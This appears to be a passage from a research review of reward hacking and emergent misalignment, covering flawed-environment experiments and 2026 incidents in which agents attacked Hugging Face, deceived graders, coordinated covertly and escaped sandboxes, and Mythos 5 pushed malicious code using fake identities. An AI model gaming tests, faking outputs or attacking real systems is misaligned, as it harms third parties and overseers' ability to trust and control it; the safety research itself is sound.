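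That reply is weaker when the reward is flawed. Once special-casing a test has earned reward, "fix the bug" no longer explains all the rewarded behaviour, but "make the test pass" does. Even then, the agent need not want reward, since a habit of satisfying tests would be enough. Turner also acknowledges that the essay doesn't analyse agents that start as pretrained language models. Such a model has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it can already think about them, and training could strengthen those thoughts. Turner's argument shows that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but not that it is unlikely in these models.

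Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) broadens Cotra's view to several related motives. An agent might want reward for the whole episode, a high return for its current action, or to remain in use. With one undiscounted reward at the end, the return from every action equals the reward for the episode, so training doesn't select between the first two motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the same point about a wider range of motives, including collections of habits. These motives can all produce the same behaviour in training and lead to different behaviour only outside it.

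The views differ most clearly about situations with no visible grader.

| What training instilled | Expected behaviour with no visible grader |
|---|---|
| A wish for reward or apparent success | Works as if graded while it thinks someone may be scoring; takes control of the reward if it can |
| A wish to remain in use | Does what it expects will keep it in use, even if that costs reward |
| A habit of doing the task | Does the task as before |
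| A habit of passing tests by any means | Special-cases tests as before, even if nobody will score the result |

Redwood Research considers the first case ambiguous, because an agent that cares only about reward may find no reward to pursue, or may act on the chance that it is still in training. Episode length also matters, because an agent has little time to seize control if it expects its reward after one short task, but much more if it treats its whole period of use as a single episode.

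Reward hacking in training can't settle whether an agent wants reward or has only learned a habit, since either would lead it to special-case a test. A better experiment keeps the task the same and changes only what the agent believes about grading, or makes it choose between the reward and the task. Researchers have tried versions of this in deliberately flawed environments. If the agent abandons the task when it believes nobody is scoring, the result is easier to interpret than if it carries on, because an agent that carries on may care about the task or may suspect a hidden grader.

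## Experiments with deliberately flawed environments

To study how learning to cheat affects a model's other behavior, researchers train the model on tasks whose verifier has a known flaw until it learns to exploit the flaw, and then test it in unrelated situations. As a control, they train another copy on the same tasks with the flaw removed. If only the copy that cheated lies or sabotages its supervisors in the tests, learning to cheat is probably the cause.

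The control is necessary because training can change behaviour for reasons other than the flaw. Suppose a model behaves badly in 2 per cent of test scenarios before training, 9 per cent after training with the flaw and 5 per cent after training without it. Cheating then accounts for 4 points of the 7-point increase, and the other 3 come from something the two runs share.

Such an experiment can show that cheating causes wider harm in a particular model. It can't show how often that happens in ordinary training, because researchers plant or leave the flaws on purpose, often choose problems the model can rarely solve honestly, and sometimes tell it how to cheat.

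The wider harm is a form of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly more broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat in its own coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests, as Golechha, Black and Bloom recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Outsiders can't repeat that experiment exactly because they don't have the environments or the model's weights.

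### Open models and three known flaws

Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, published the closest open replication in March 2026. They used two open-weight model families: Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were competition programming problems, filtered so that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, solved only about 5 per cent of them. The verifier had three flaws, which let a program make every comparison with the right answer succeed, stop before the tests checked anything, or alter the reported result. The model earned four points for passing the tests and one for putting its reasoning in the right format.

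Training can reinforce cheating only after the model has tried it, so Golechha and colleagues told models about the flaws in one of two ways. Some models received hints that described the flaws and instructed them not to use them. Others first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers, that discussed the flaws. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models trained on these documents named the specific flaws in 25 to 30 per cent of their answers, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for the original models. They still rarely used the flaws unless a prompt encouraged it.

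With hints, all four models learned to cheat in most runs. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned it and neither GPT-OSS model did.

The researchers started from Anthropic's six misalignment tests and dropped two. One had counted evasive answers such as "I do not have goals" as misaligned, and the other required a decoding skill that most open models lack. Two of the remaining tests consist of questions, and two put the model in a scenario. In the first scenario, a company is about to introduce a monitoring system that can detect misalignment, and the model comes across information it could use for blackmail to stop it. In the second, the model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human colleague is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation. The judge counted answers as misaligned only if they showed clear ill intent, and ignored confused or garbled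 ones.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses. It includes some of the worst runs with hints and, among the runs with documents, all those in which the model learned to cheat.

| Run | General questions | Questions about alignment | Stopping the monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, hints | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, hints | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
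| Olmo 32B, hints | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Nearly all the misalignment appears in the two scenarios. It also varies a lot between runs that differ only in random seed. One of the two Olmo 7B models framed its colleague in 65 per cent of attempts, and the other did so in 39 per cent.

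An average over all the tests doesn't show that the model from the worst run in the table was nearly harmless on three tests and dangerous on one. Golechha and colleagues give that run an overall score of 12.8 per cent. This is the sum of its four results divided by six, so the two dropped tests apparently count as zeros. Dividing by four instead gives 19.3 per cent.

Most of the models trained with hints did worse than their controls in the two scenarios, but GPT-OSS 120B hardly differed from its control. Among the models trained with documents, Olmo 32B's overall score rose clearly above its control's. The evidence for Olmo 7B's overall score is weaker because its control also drifted towards misalignment, but framing increased significantly in both Olmo models.

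Before any reinforcement learning, the documents alone raised the overall misalignment score of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, though not of the two smaller models. Comparing a finished model with the original would therefore overstate how much of the misalignment came from cheating. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents which discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it can also make a model cheat more or less.

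Low misalignment scores may partly reflect how these models respond to the tests. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B directly on insecure code, the standard way to produce emergent misalignment, its overall score rose by only about 4 points. They also found that telling a misaligned Olmo 32B it was being evaluated improved its behaviour more than telling it to act ethically. This second result comes from small samples, but it suggests that models may look safer than they are when they recognise a test.

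### When the reasoning leaves out the cheating

Golechha and colleagues compared runs that differed only in the strength of the KL penalty. With a strength of 0.02 instead of 0, the models still learned to cheat, but their chain of thought more often described an honest attempt at the problem, while the program that followed exploited a flaw. The researchers call such reasoning unfaithful because it doesn't match what the model does. The prompt had told the model to keep its reasoning and actions consistent.

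The first comparison used very few runs, so the team returned to it in June 2026. The penalty increased unfaithful reasoning in all three repetitions with Olmo 32B. In a single comparison with Qwen2.5-32B, about 70 per cent of the reasoning was already unfaithful without the penalty, and nearly all of it was unfaithful with the penalty.

The likely mechanism follows from the form of the penalty. For each token it charges approximately

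β × log(trained model's probability / original model's probability)

Suppose the trained model begins a remark about cheating with probability 0.5, while the original model would have done so with probability 0.001. With β = 0.02, the penalty is 0.02 × log 500, or about 0.12, which is small compared with the reward for passing the tests. But if the model can cheat without first thinking it through in words, it gets that reward whether or not its reasoning mentions the flaw, so it can leave out the remark and avoid the penalty without losing any reward. The program has to contain the exploit to pass, so the reward outweighs the penalty for writing the exploit.

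Two further experiments support this account. Applying the penalty only to the program, and not to the reasoning, roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Deducting half a point when the reasoning didn't match the program removed almost all of it. However, a model trained with this deduction can learn to satisfy the judge that reads its reasoning without becoming more honest.

Models that reasoned openly about cheating were about three times as misaligned in the team's tests as those that didn't. A model may learn more about what kind of agent it is from cheating deliberately than from using a memorised trick. Models with unfaithful reasoning may also have hidden their intentions in the tests, causing the judge to miss some of their misalignment. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a chain of thought that never mentions cheating is poor evidence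 that training has not rewarded cheating.

### Cheating without broader misalignment

In June 2026, Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov described an experiment that removed the hints and the documents. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports training GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on flawed coding environments by reinforcement learning alone. Both models found their first exploits without much difficulty.

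Some of the environments were existing software benchmarks, and others were new. Yudelson and Ivanov wanted a variety of flaws, so that the models would have to examine each task instead of memorising one trick. They only partly succeeded, because both models found an exploit that worked across a whole set of tasks designed to have none.

GPT-OSS often wrote something like "let's cheat" before cheating. Kimi never wrote that it was going to cheat, although some of its exploits took several steps.

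The cheating spread to some new environments. Both models cheated more than before on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems whose tests no correct program can pass, and in a chess game against a much stronger program. In another new environment, where an agent could speed up a calculation by taking more than its share of processors, cheating increased steadily over training. The agent cheated there in more than one way, including one the researchers had not expected.

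The spread had clear limits. The models often tried the first exploit that came to mind and stopped if it failed. In a maze task, they exploited the file that calculated the score when they looked for it, but they seldom looked. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that training taught the models a collection of tricks and a mild preference for using them, but not a general drive to obtain reward. A slight length penalty during training may also have discouraged the models from exploring.

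On Anthropic's six misalignment tests, both models scored about zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring scenario both before and after. An automated auditor that held longer conversations with GPT-OSS found no significant change. These comparisons use the original models instead of controls trained in environments without the flaws. The lack of controls would matter more if there were an increase in scores to explain.

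The researchers then tried to provoke emergent misalignment. Partway through training, they added prompts that forbade cheating and described it as a sign of a dangerous, misaligned model. They reasoned that a model that cheated anyway might learn to disregard ethical instructions in general. Cheating dropped briefly and then recovered, and the model never mentioned the prohibition. After about 50 more updates, the misalignment scores were essentially unchanged.

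OpenAI had found an intermediate result a year earlier. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on about 80 per cent of programming tasks under a weak grader. A control model trained on the same kinds of tasks under a stricter grader almost never cheated. Both models scored zero on the main misalignment test, which counted only malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts.

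Narrower tests did reveal a difference. When a question required a tool it didn't have, the cheating model was more likely than the control to answer confidently, as though it had used the tool. It was also more likely to remove safety checks that reduced efficiency. Both tendencies increased during its training, while the control's false answers about tools became rarer. Both resemble cheating on a test, since they make the result look good at the expense of something the user wanted.

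Reinforcement learning can produce broad misalignment, despite the zero on the main test. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini models with graders that rewarded insecure code or bad advice on health, law or car maintenance. These models became broadly misaligned, and their reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". A single numerical reward per response was enough to cause this. The kind of behavior rewarded therefore seems to matter, since harmful advice to a user suggests a malicious character more strongly than a manipulated test does.

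### A replication with a clear effect

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that an open model became broadly misaligned after cheating in training. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution could not pass. The prompt contained hints about the flaws. They ran the training five times, and the control runs used a version of the environment without the flaws.

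The overall misalignment score averages ten measures: eight ratings from an automated auditor, plus the monitoring and framing scenarios. Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never did. Adding a sentence to the training prompt that described cheating as acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting, largely prevented this rise.

Jose and Stastny also tested whether documents could have the same protective effect. They wrote about 56,000 texts that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. A model trained on these texts defended that view in debate and rated its own cheating more favourably. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model trained without them. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without them. Only one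 of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five produces a difference this large, so chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.008).

Another set of about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat doesn't normally change how the model reasons about ethics, but a model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons much more often after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny infer that documents can create a new association but that it is hard to use them to break an old one. They think the model's original training data probably taught it to associate cheating with misalignment, and that the texts praising cheating may have strengthened this association.

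### Why the results differ

The experiments agree that models learn to cheat when a verifier rewards it. They disagree about what follows.

| Experiment | Model | How the model came to cheat | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Hints | Low, mostly in two scenarios |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 | Documents | Up to 65 per cent in one scenario, low elsewhere |
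| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Hints | Clear rise over the control |
| Wang and colleagues | o3-mini family | Weak grader | Zero on the main test, but more deception about tools and sabotage of oversight |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5 | Reinforcement learning alone | About zero |

The choice of model probably matters a lot. GPT-OSS 120B showed little broader misalignment with hints and none without them, although two teams trained it in different environments. GPT-OSS, Kimi and o3-mini had all learned to reason at length before these experiments, whereas Llama 3.3 and the Olmo versions had not. Earlier training may have taught the reasoning models to treat a test as a puzzle separate from their general conduct. But it didn't make them immune, because Yudelson and Ivanov produced emergent misalignment in both of their models by fine-tuning them on insecure code. Size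 doesn't explain the differences between models, since the worst runs in the British study came from the smallest one.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that many open models have a weak sense of self. A model that barely distinguishes its own character from other characters may be less likely to generalise from "I did something bad" to "I am bad". They propose giving such models more character training before letting them cheat, but they haven't tested this.

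Documents can't be the whole explanation either, because Llama and some of the Olmo models became misaligned with hints alone. Yudelson and Ivanov point out that a hint may have the same effect as a document, by presenting several unrelated tricks as instances of cheating. A model that finds the tricks by itself may never connect them. If so, results from experiments with hints and documents overstate the danger of ordinary training, in which nobody explains the flaws. However, ordinary training data already include a great deal of writing about reward hacking.

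Researchers have suggested opposite effects for the variety of flaws. Golechha and colleagues expected that a model would memorise the flaws if there were only three, and that more variety would force it to learn a general tendency to seek reward and so become more misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov used more variety and found almost no misalignment. They consider the possibility that a few tricks that always work encourage a single identity as a cheater, while many different tricks become separate skills. Jose and Stastny's result shows that misalignment doesn't require variety, since their environment had only a few simple flaws. Nobody has yet varied the number of flaws while keeping the model and everything else the same.

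A longer run wouldn't necessarily produce more misalignment. Jose and Stastny needed only 24 updates with four problems each. Their models soon cheated in nearly every attempt. All the attempts in a group then earned the same reward, so GRPO had nothing left to reinforce, and misalignment levelled off at the same time. More updates can therefore have an effect only if the models still have something new to learn from the environments. Yudelson and Ivanov rotated their environments, but they can't rule out that better settings or a longer run would have changed the outcome. They trained Kimi less successfully than GPT-OSS, and GPT-OSS began to produce random tokens at the end of its run.

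Differences between the tests may account for some of the disagreement. The teams used different judges, and the two that ran the same scenarios on different models also combined the scores differently. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. A model that scores near zero on general questions might therefore still behave badly in situations that resemble its training tasks, which is a reason to test those situations too.

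Anthropic's more recent work used a setting closer to the training tasks. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that in August 2026 a model Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in controlled programming environments also escaped a sandbox and sought credentials in simulated cybersecurity tests. The evidence overall shows that cheating can cause wider harm, but not that it generally does. Experiments that don't find this effect are also less likely to be published, so it may look more common than it is.

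### Signs before the cheating starts

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied what a model learns before it cheats regularly. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B against an incomplete set of tests with three flaws, and also scored its programs on a complete set not used in training. The pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86 per cent. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent near update 100, then fell to 12 per cent. Theory predicts this rise and fall in true performance for some flawed rewards.

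Throughout training, the researchers showed the model a fixed collection of programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how a wrong program might get past them. The model learned to judge correctness around update 27, to predict the test results around update 47, and to explain the exploits around update 103. Sustained cheating, in at least a quarter of attempts, began only around update 164.

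The model's reasoning about cheating programs changed too. At update 40, it described 82 per cent of them as correct solutions. By update 200, it described only 14 per cent as correct and 74 per cent as wrong. The model apparently didn't distinguish cheating from solving the task when it began to cheat, and learned to do so only later.

Beigi and colleagues combined the answers into a score, the share of cheating programs on which the model answered all three questions well. This score predicted later cheating better than the model's current rate of cheating did. Some versions of the model with a high score cheated in under 5 per cent of attempts at first, but in 37 per cent after 20 more updates. Versions with a low score that were already cheating in 15 to 30 per cent of attempts reached only 25 per cent. This would mean that a low rate of cheating gives a developer little assurance that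 the rate will stay low if the model can already explain how to cheat.

At about update 180, the researchers repaired the reward for one copy of the model by switching it to the complete tests. Its cheating fell from 40 per cent to 6 per cent within 20 updates and eventually to 3 per cent, while its score hardly changed. When they brought back the flawed tests after 80 updates, sustained cheating returned in 22 updates, compared with 164 the first time.

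Beigi and colleagues take this as a sign that the better reward suppressed the behaviour but left the underlying ability intact. The relapse may have been fast simply because some cheating remained. If an agent still cheats in 3 per cent of attempts, about 22 per cent of groups of eight attempts (1 − 0.97⁸) contain at least one example for GRPO to reinforce. Under either explanation, fixing a verifier late in training doesn't return the model to its original state.

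The score measures knowledge more directly than motive, since a careful code reviewer could answer all three questions without wanting to cheat. To test whether this knowledge contributes to cheating, the researchers removed the corresponding patterns from the model's internal activity. Cheating fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without a grader fell only from 61 to 59 per cent. Ordinary failures on the flawed tests also increased, so the patterns appear to help the model pass tests in general as well as cheat on them.

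Across versions of the model, the score also accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. The score started to rise about 45 updates before the misaligned answers did, which makes it a possible warning sign. But many things change steadily during training, and any of them that changed early would show a similar relationship. Beigi and colleagues don't claim that the relationship establishes a cause.

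### Loopholes in simulated regulations

A law, like a verifier, can set measurable conditions while leaving part of its purpose unstated. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated environments around such rules. In 32 of them, they used real regulations as they stood before authorities closed their loopholes. The other 40 contained invented loopholes, and half of those environments were set in fictional worlds.

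The model, a Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, reads the rules and a scoring formula and writes a plan. Its prompt includes no instruction to look for loopholes. A second language model translates the plan into actions and works out the result from fixed instructions. In an environment about air fares, for example, the traveller earns points for arriving cheaply and loses points for penalties. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against it for the next round.

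Plans from the trained model exploited loopholes matching 61 per cent of the historical amendments, while the same number of plans from the untrained model matched 54 per cent. The model could therefore find most of these loopholes before training, although Liu and colleagues stress that reward alone led the model to them. On the invented rules, training did no better than the best method without it, and in the fictional worlds it did worse, at 52 per cent against 61.

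The model may also have already read about the real loopholes, since they were public. It wasn't told to look for loopholes, but the reward favoured plans that beat the best score so far, and the growing list of prohibited exploits gave clues to where others might be. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model will exploit a gap in the rules when its reward favours doing so than that it develops a preference for exploiting gaps.

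There is some evidence that the skill transfers. Training on the historical rules improved performance on the invented rules by over 15 points more than training on the invented rules directly. However, that figure comes from the best version of the model, picked afterwards, which tends to exaggerate a gain. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the model also became deceptive or harmful elsewhere, so the result isn't direct evidence about emergent misalignment.

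Ordinary safeguards had little effect. The model often refused when asked outright for weaknesses in a regulation, but almost never when asked for a high score under the same regulation. Making the penalties in the scoring formula up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but did not much reduce the total number. In three high-stakes environments, a KL penalty made hardly any difference. Making sampling less random was the most effective change there, and it lowered the share of amendments covered from 70 to 57 per cent. When the researchers asked the model to review its own plans, it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes as exploitative. It reliably caught those with an obvious legal or ethical problem, but missed many that depended on ambiguous procedures or on how several rules interact.

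## What has been observed in finished models

In July 2026, agents running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real computer systems during security tests. Outcome training is an obvious possible cause, because the agents were looking for unintended ways to pass, but this is an inference. People outside a company see only how its finished models behave. That behaviour also reflects training on internet text, other models' examples and human preferences, as well as the instructions and tools the models receive.

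A developer's records can support that inference. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, show whether a behaviour appeared before or after reinforcement learning. Records of training episodes show whether the behaviour occurred there and earned reward. A developer can also repair faulty environments and see whether the next model behaves better, though successive models usually differ in other ways. Outsiders rarely see this evidence. Soon after OpenAI disclosed its incident, the independent evaluator METR called for investigations that trace an agent's motives to its training and the conditions of its use, The Decoder reported.

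### An attack to learn how the grader worked

ExploitGym is a benchmark that tests whether an agent can break into software. Each task gives the agent a known weakness in a program, which it must use to retrieve a flag, a secret string that proves the attack worked. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. OpenAI intended the sandboxes to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability.

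The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be solved using the specified weakness. The share may be lower, since by OpenAI's count models have solved all but 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) at least once. Agents stuck on seemingly impossible tasks searched their environment for another way to pass, and found that they could leave each other messages through the service they used to install software. About 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones.

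For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

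Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the right one without attacking anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They then spent much of their effort trying to deceive this grader, for example by replacing the target program with an easier one or by faking the output of their own commands. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring, and less for solutions, because many had already decided that their tasks had none. As METR understands it, the grader they expected did not exist. OpenAI's setup didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the one they had.

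OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to find the solutions online. In both accounts the agents were trying to pass, but METR's suggests a more general strategy, because knowledge of the grader would help with every task and not only the one whose solution was stolen.

A wish to pass their own tests doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some put their own task at risk by running experiments to gather information for the group. Many of these had already seen the flag and expected the grader to reject them, so they had little to lose, but also nothing to gain. METR describes a general inclination to help other agents, and an OpenAI researcher suggested that it came from training on tasks where agents work together. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in, although agents recognised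 in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical.

The attackers ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into a third party's cloud sandbox and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

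METR's account of the motives has some weak points. The investigators couldn't question the research model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. Their agreed scope didn't include how the behaviour arose in training.

### What OpenAI's training records show

OpenAI looked for the origin by reviewing the reasoning, actions and final outputs in millions of past attempts. It found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident. In most cases the agent had looked up an answer on a public website or in a project's version history.

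Some agents went further. One had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, which it could test only by sending inputs and comparing outputs. It found a way to write files to the place where the original was stored, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post on a simulated social media site with a particular time stamp, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, gave itself administrator access, changed the time and was also rewarded. This kind of probing also became more common over one of the runs.

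The message board also had a forerunner in training. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. The research model trained while agents were using this earlier board.

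Some of OpenAI's training tasks were unintentionally impossible because of missing files, broken tools and other faults that are hard to eliminate from very large runs. An agent given such a task can earn reward only through a shortcut, and a group-relative method reinforces a shortcut most strongly when every honest attempt fails.

These records are the most direct evidence that outcome rewards contributed to the incident. The behaviour occurred in training, earned reward and became more common, as expected from policy gradient training. But OpenAI had no control run without the faulty tasks. The model's abilities grew during training, and a more capable agent will find more flaws even if it is no more inclined to use them. The review also relied partly on the model's chain of thought, so a model that began to write more openly about cheating would have appeared to cheat more.

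### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated computer networks, where the agents had to find a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

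In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

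By these counts, Mythos 5 broke the rules in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the violations, since agents also broke the rules when they had the instructions they needed.

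AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis in October. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted the test from one point in the transcript with Mythos 5 and three other models, under similar conditions. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of its replays, and the other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. Something about Mythos 5 therefore made the attack more likely, but the comparison doesn't show whether that came from outcome rewards.

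AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, edited to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall. The model often agreed that attacking would be harmful and then attacked anyway. It sometimes wrongly concluded that a real target was simulated, but never the reverse.

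### Anthropic's search for a cause

Anthropic had already found similar reasoning in four other incidents, which it analysed in September. In these, Claude models had reached real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

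Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet around it was a simulation. It clearly recognised signs that the systems were real at only about 1 per cent of its steps. Anthropic later showed the tool outputs, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to come from real systems. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model read the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

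Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause. A classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and in 2.0 per cent late in the run. In 42 per cent of the flagged episodes, the model's reasoning included the claim that the tests would not check for a violation. If outcome rewards had steadily reinforced this reasoning, it would probably have become more common, as cheating did at OpenAI. But Anthropic is unsure how closely these mild cases relate to the incident.

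A much smaller group, about 0.025 per cent of episodes, looks more like the incident. In these, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or application was simulated. For example, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card and noted that it was in a sandbox anyway. Flaws in some of these tasks had made the intended solution unavailable. The environments were in fact simulated, and Anthropic suggests that training in so many simulations may lead a model to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. A model could learn that assumption even if every verifier worked perfectly.

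In the closest thing to a controlled test, Anthropic took a checkpoint of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained one copy with additional environments that teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward only accepting failure. Anthropic had left early versions of these environments out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the copy with the additional environments 2.8. The choice of environments therefore affects biased reasoning, but the result doesn't show where the biased reasoning first came from.

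Anthropic also suspects that better training environments explain why its newer models behave better. It tested eight Claude models in simulations of the incidents and of related situations. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action during a security exercise or tried to escape its sandbox during other technical work.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
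|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

The newest models clearly try to leave the sandbox less often, but their results on the security exercise are less encouraging. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better on it than Mythos 5, but worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The recent improvement on that exercise may therefore reflect how unusual Mythos 5 was more than a steady effect of better environments.

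Some of the evidence for blaming flawed environments comes from a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that this training used 80 real environments with known or suspected loopholes. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the model attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight models in the table attacked in any. Flawed environments can therefore produce such behaviour, but most of the environments used to train released models had no known flaw. In a spring 2026 review, Anthropic flagged over 10 per cent of its environments for problems ranging from loopholes to broken tasks. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

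### Reasoning about graders and about training

Models sometimes write about their graders during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote such notes when the prompt did not. It had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint from before the habit appeared.

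OpenAI found more direct attempts at deception by models involved in the Hugging Face incident, which sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs so that an automated grader would not notice that they had cheated. They were explicit about this in their chain of thought, and OpenAI saw little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. METR noticed that the agents tried to alter the record of their actions but not their reasoning, which would have given them away. One possible reason is that OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought, so the models may have learned that graders don't check it.

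This bears on Turner's argument that training reinforces thoughts about reward only if those thoughts help to produce the rewarded action. Some models evidently think about their graders before they act. However, the ExploitGym agents had a reason to think about the scoring, because their prompt included a warning that they would fail if they used any other weakness. The notes to an absent reviewer are better evidence of a habit that carries over between tasks, but they don't show that the model valued reward for its own sake.

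In principle, a model could also reason about how training will change it. If it believes that one answer is right but that the grader expects another, it might give the expected answer so that training does not weaken its honesty. This reasoning would be partly correct, because a verifier that marks honest answers wrong does discourage them. But giving the expected answer doesn't protect honesty either, because the update then reinforces writing what the grader wants. Such reasoning would also make training records harder to interpret, because a model that chooses its answers with the next update in mind may behave differently once training is over.

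### What a low rate of cheating means

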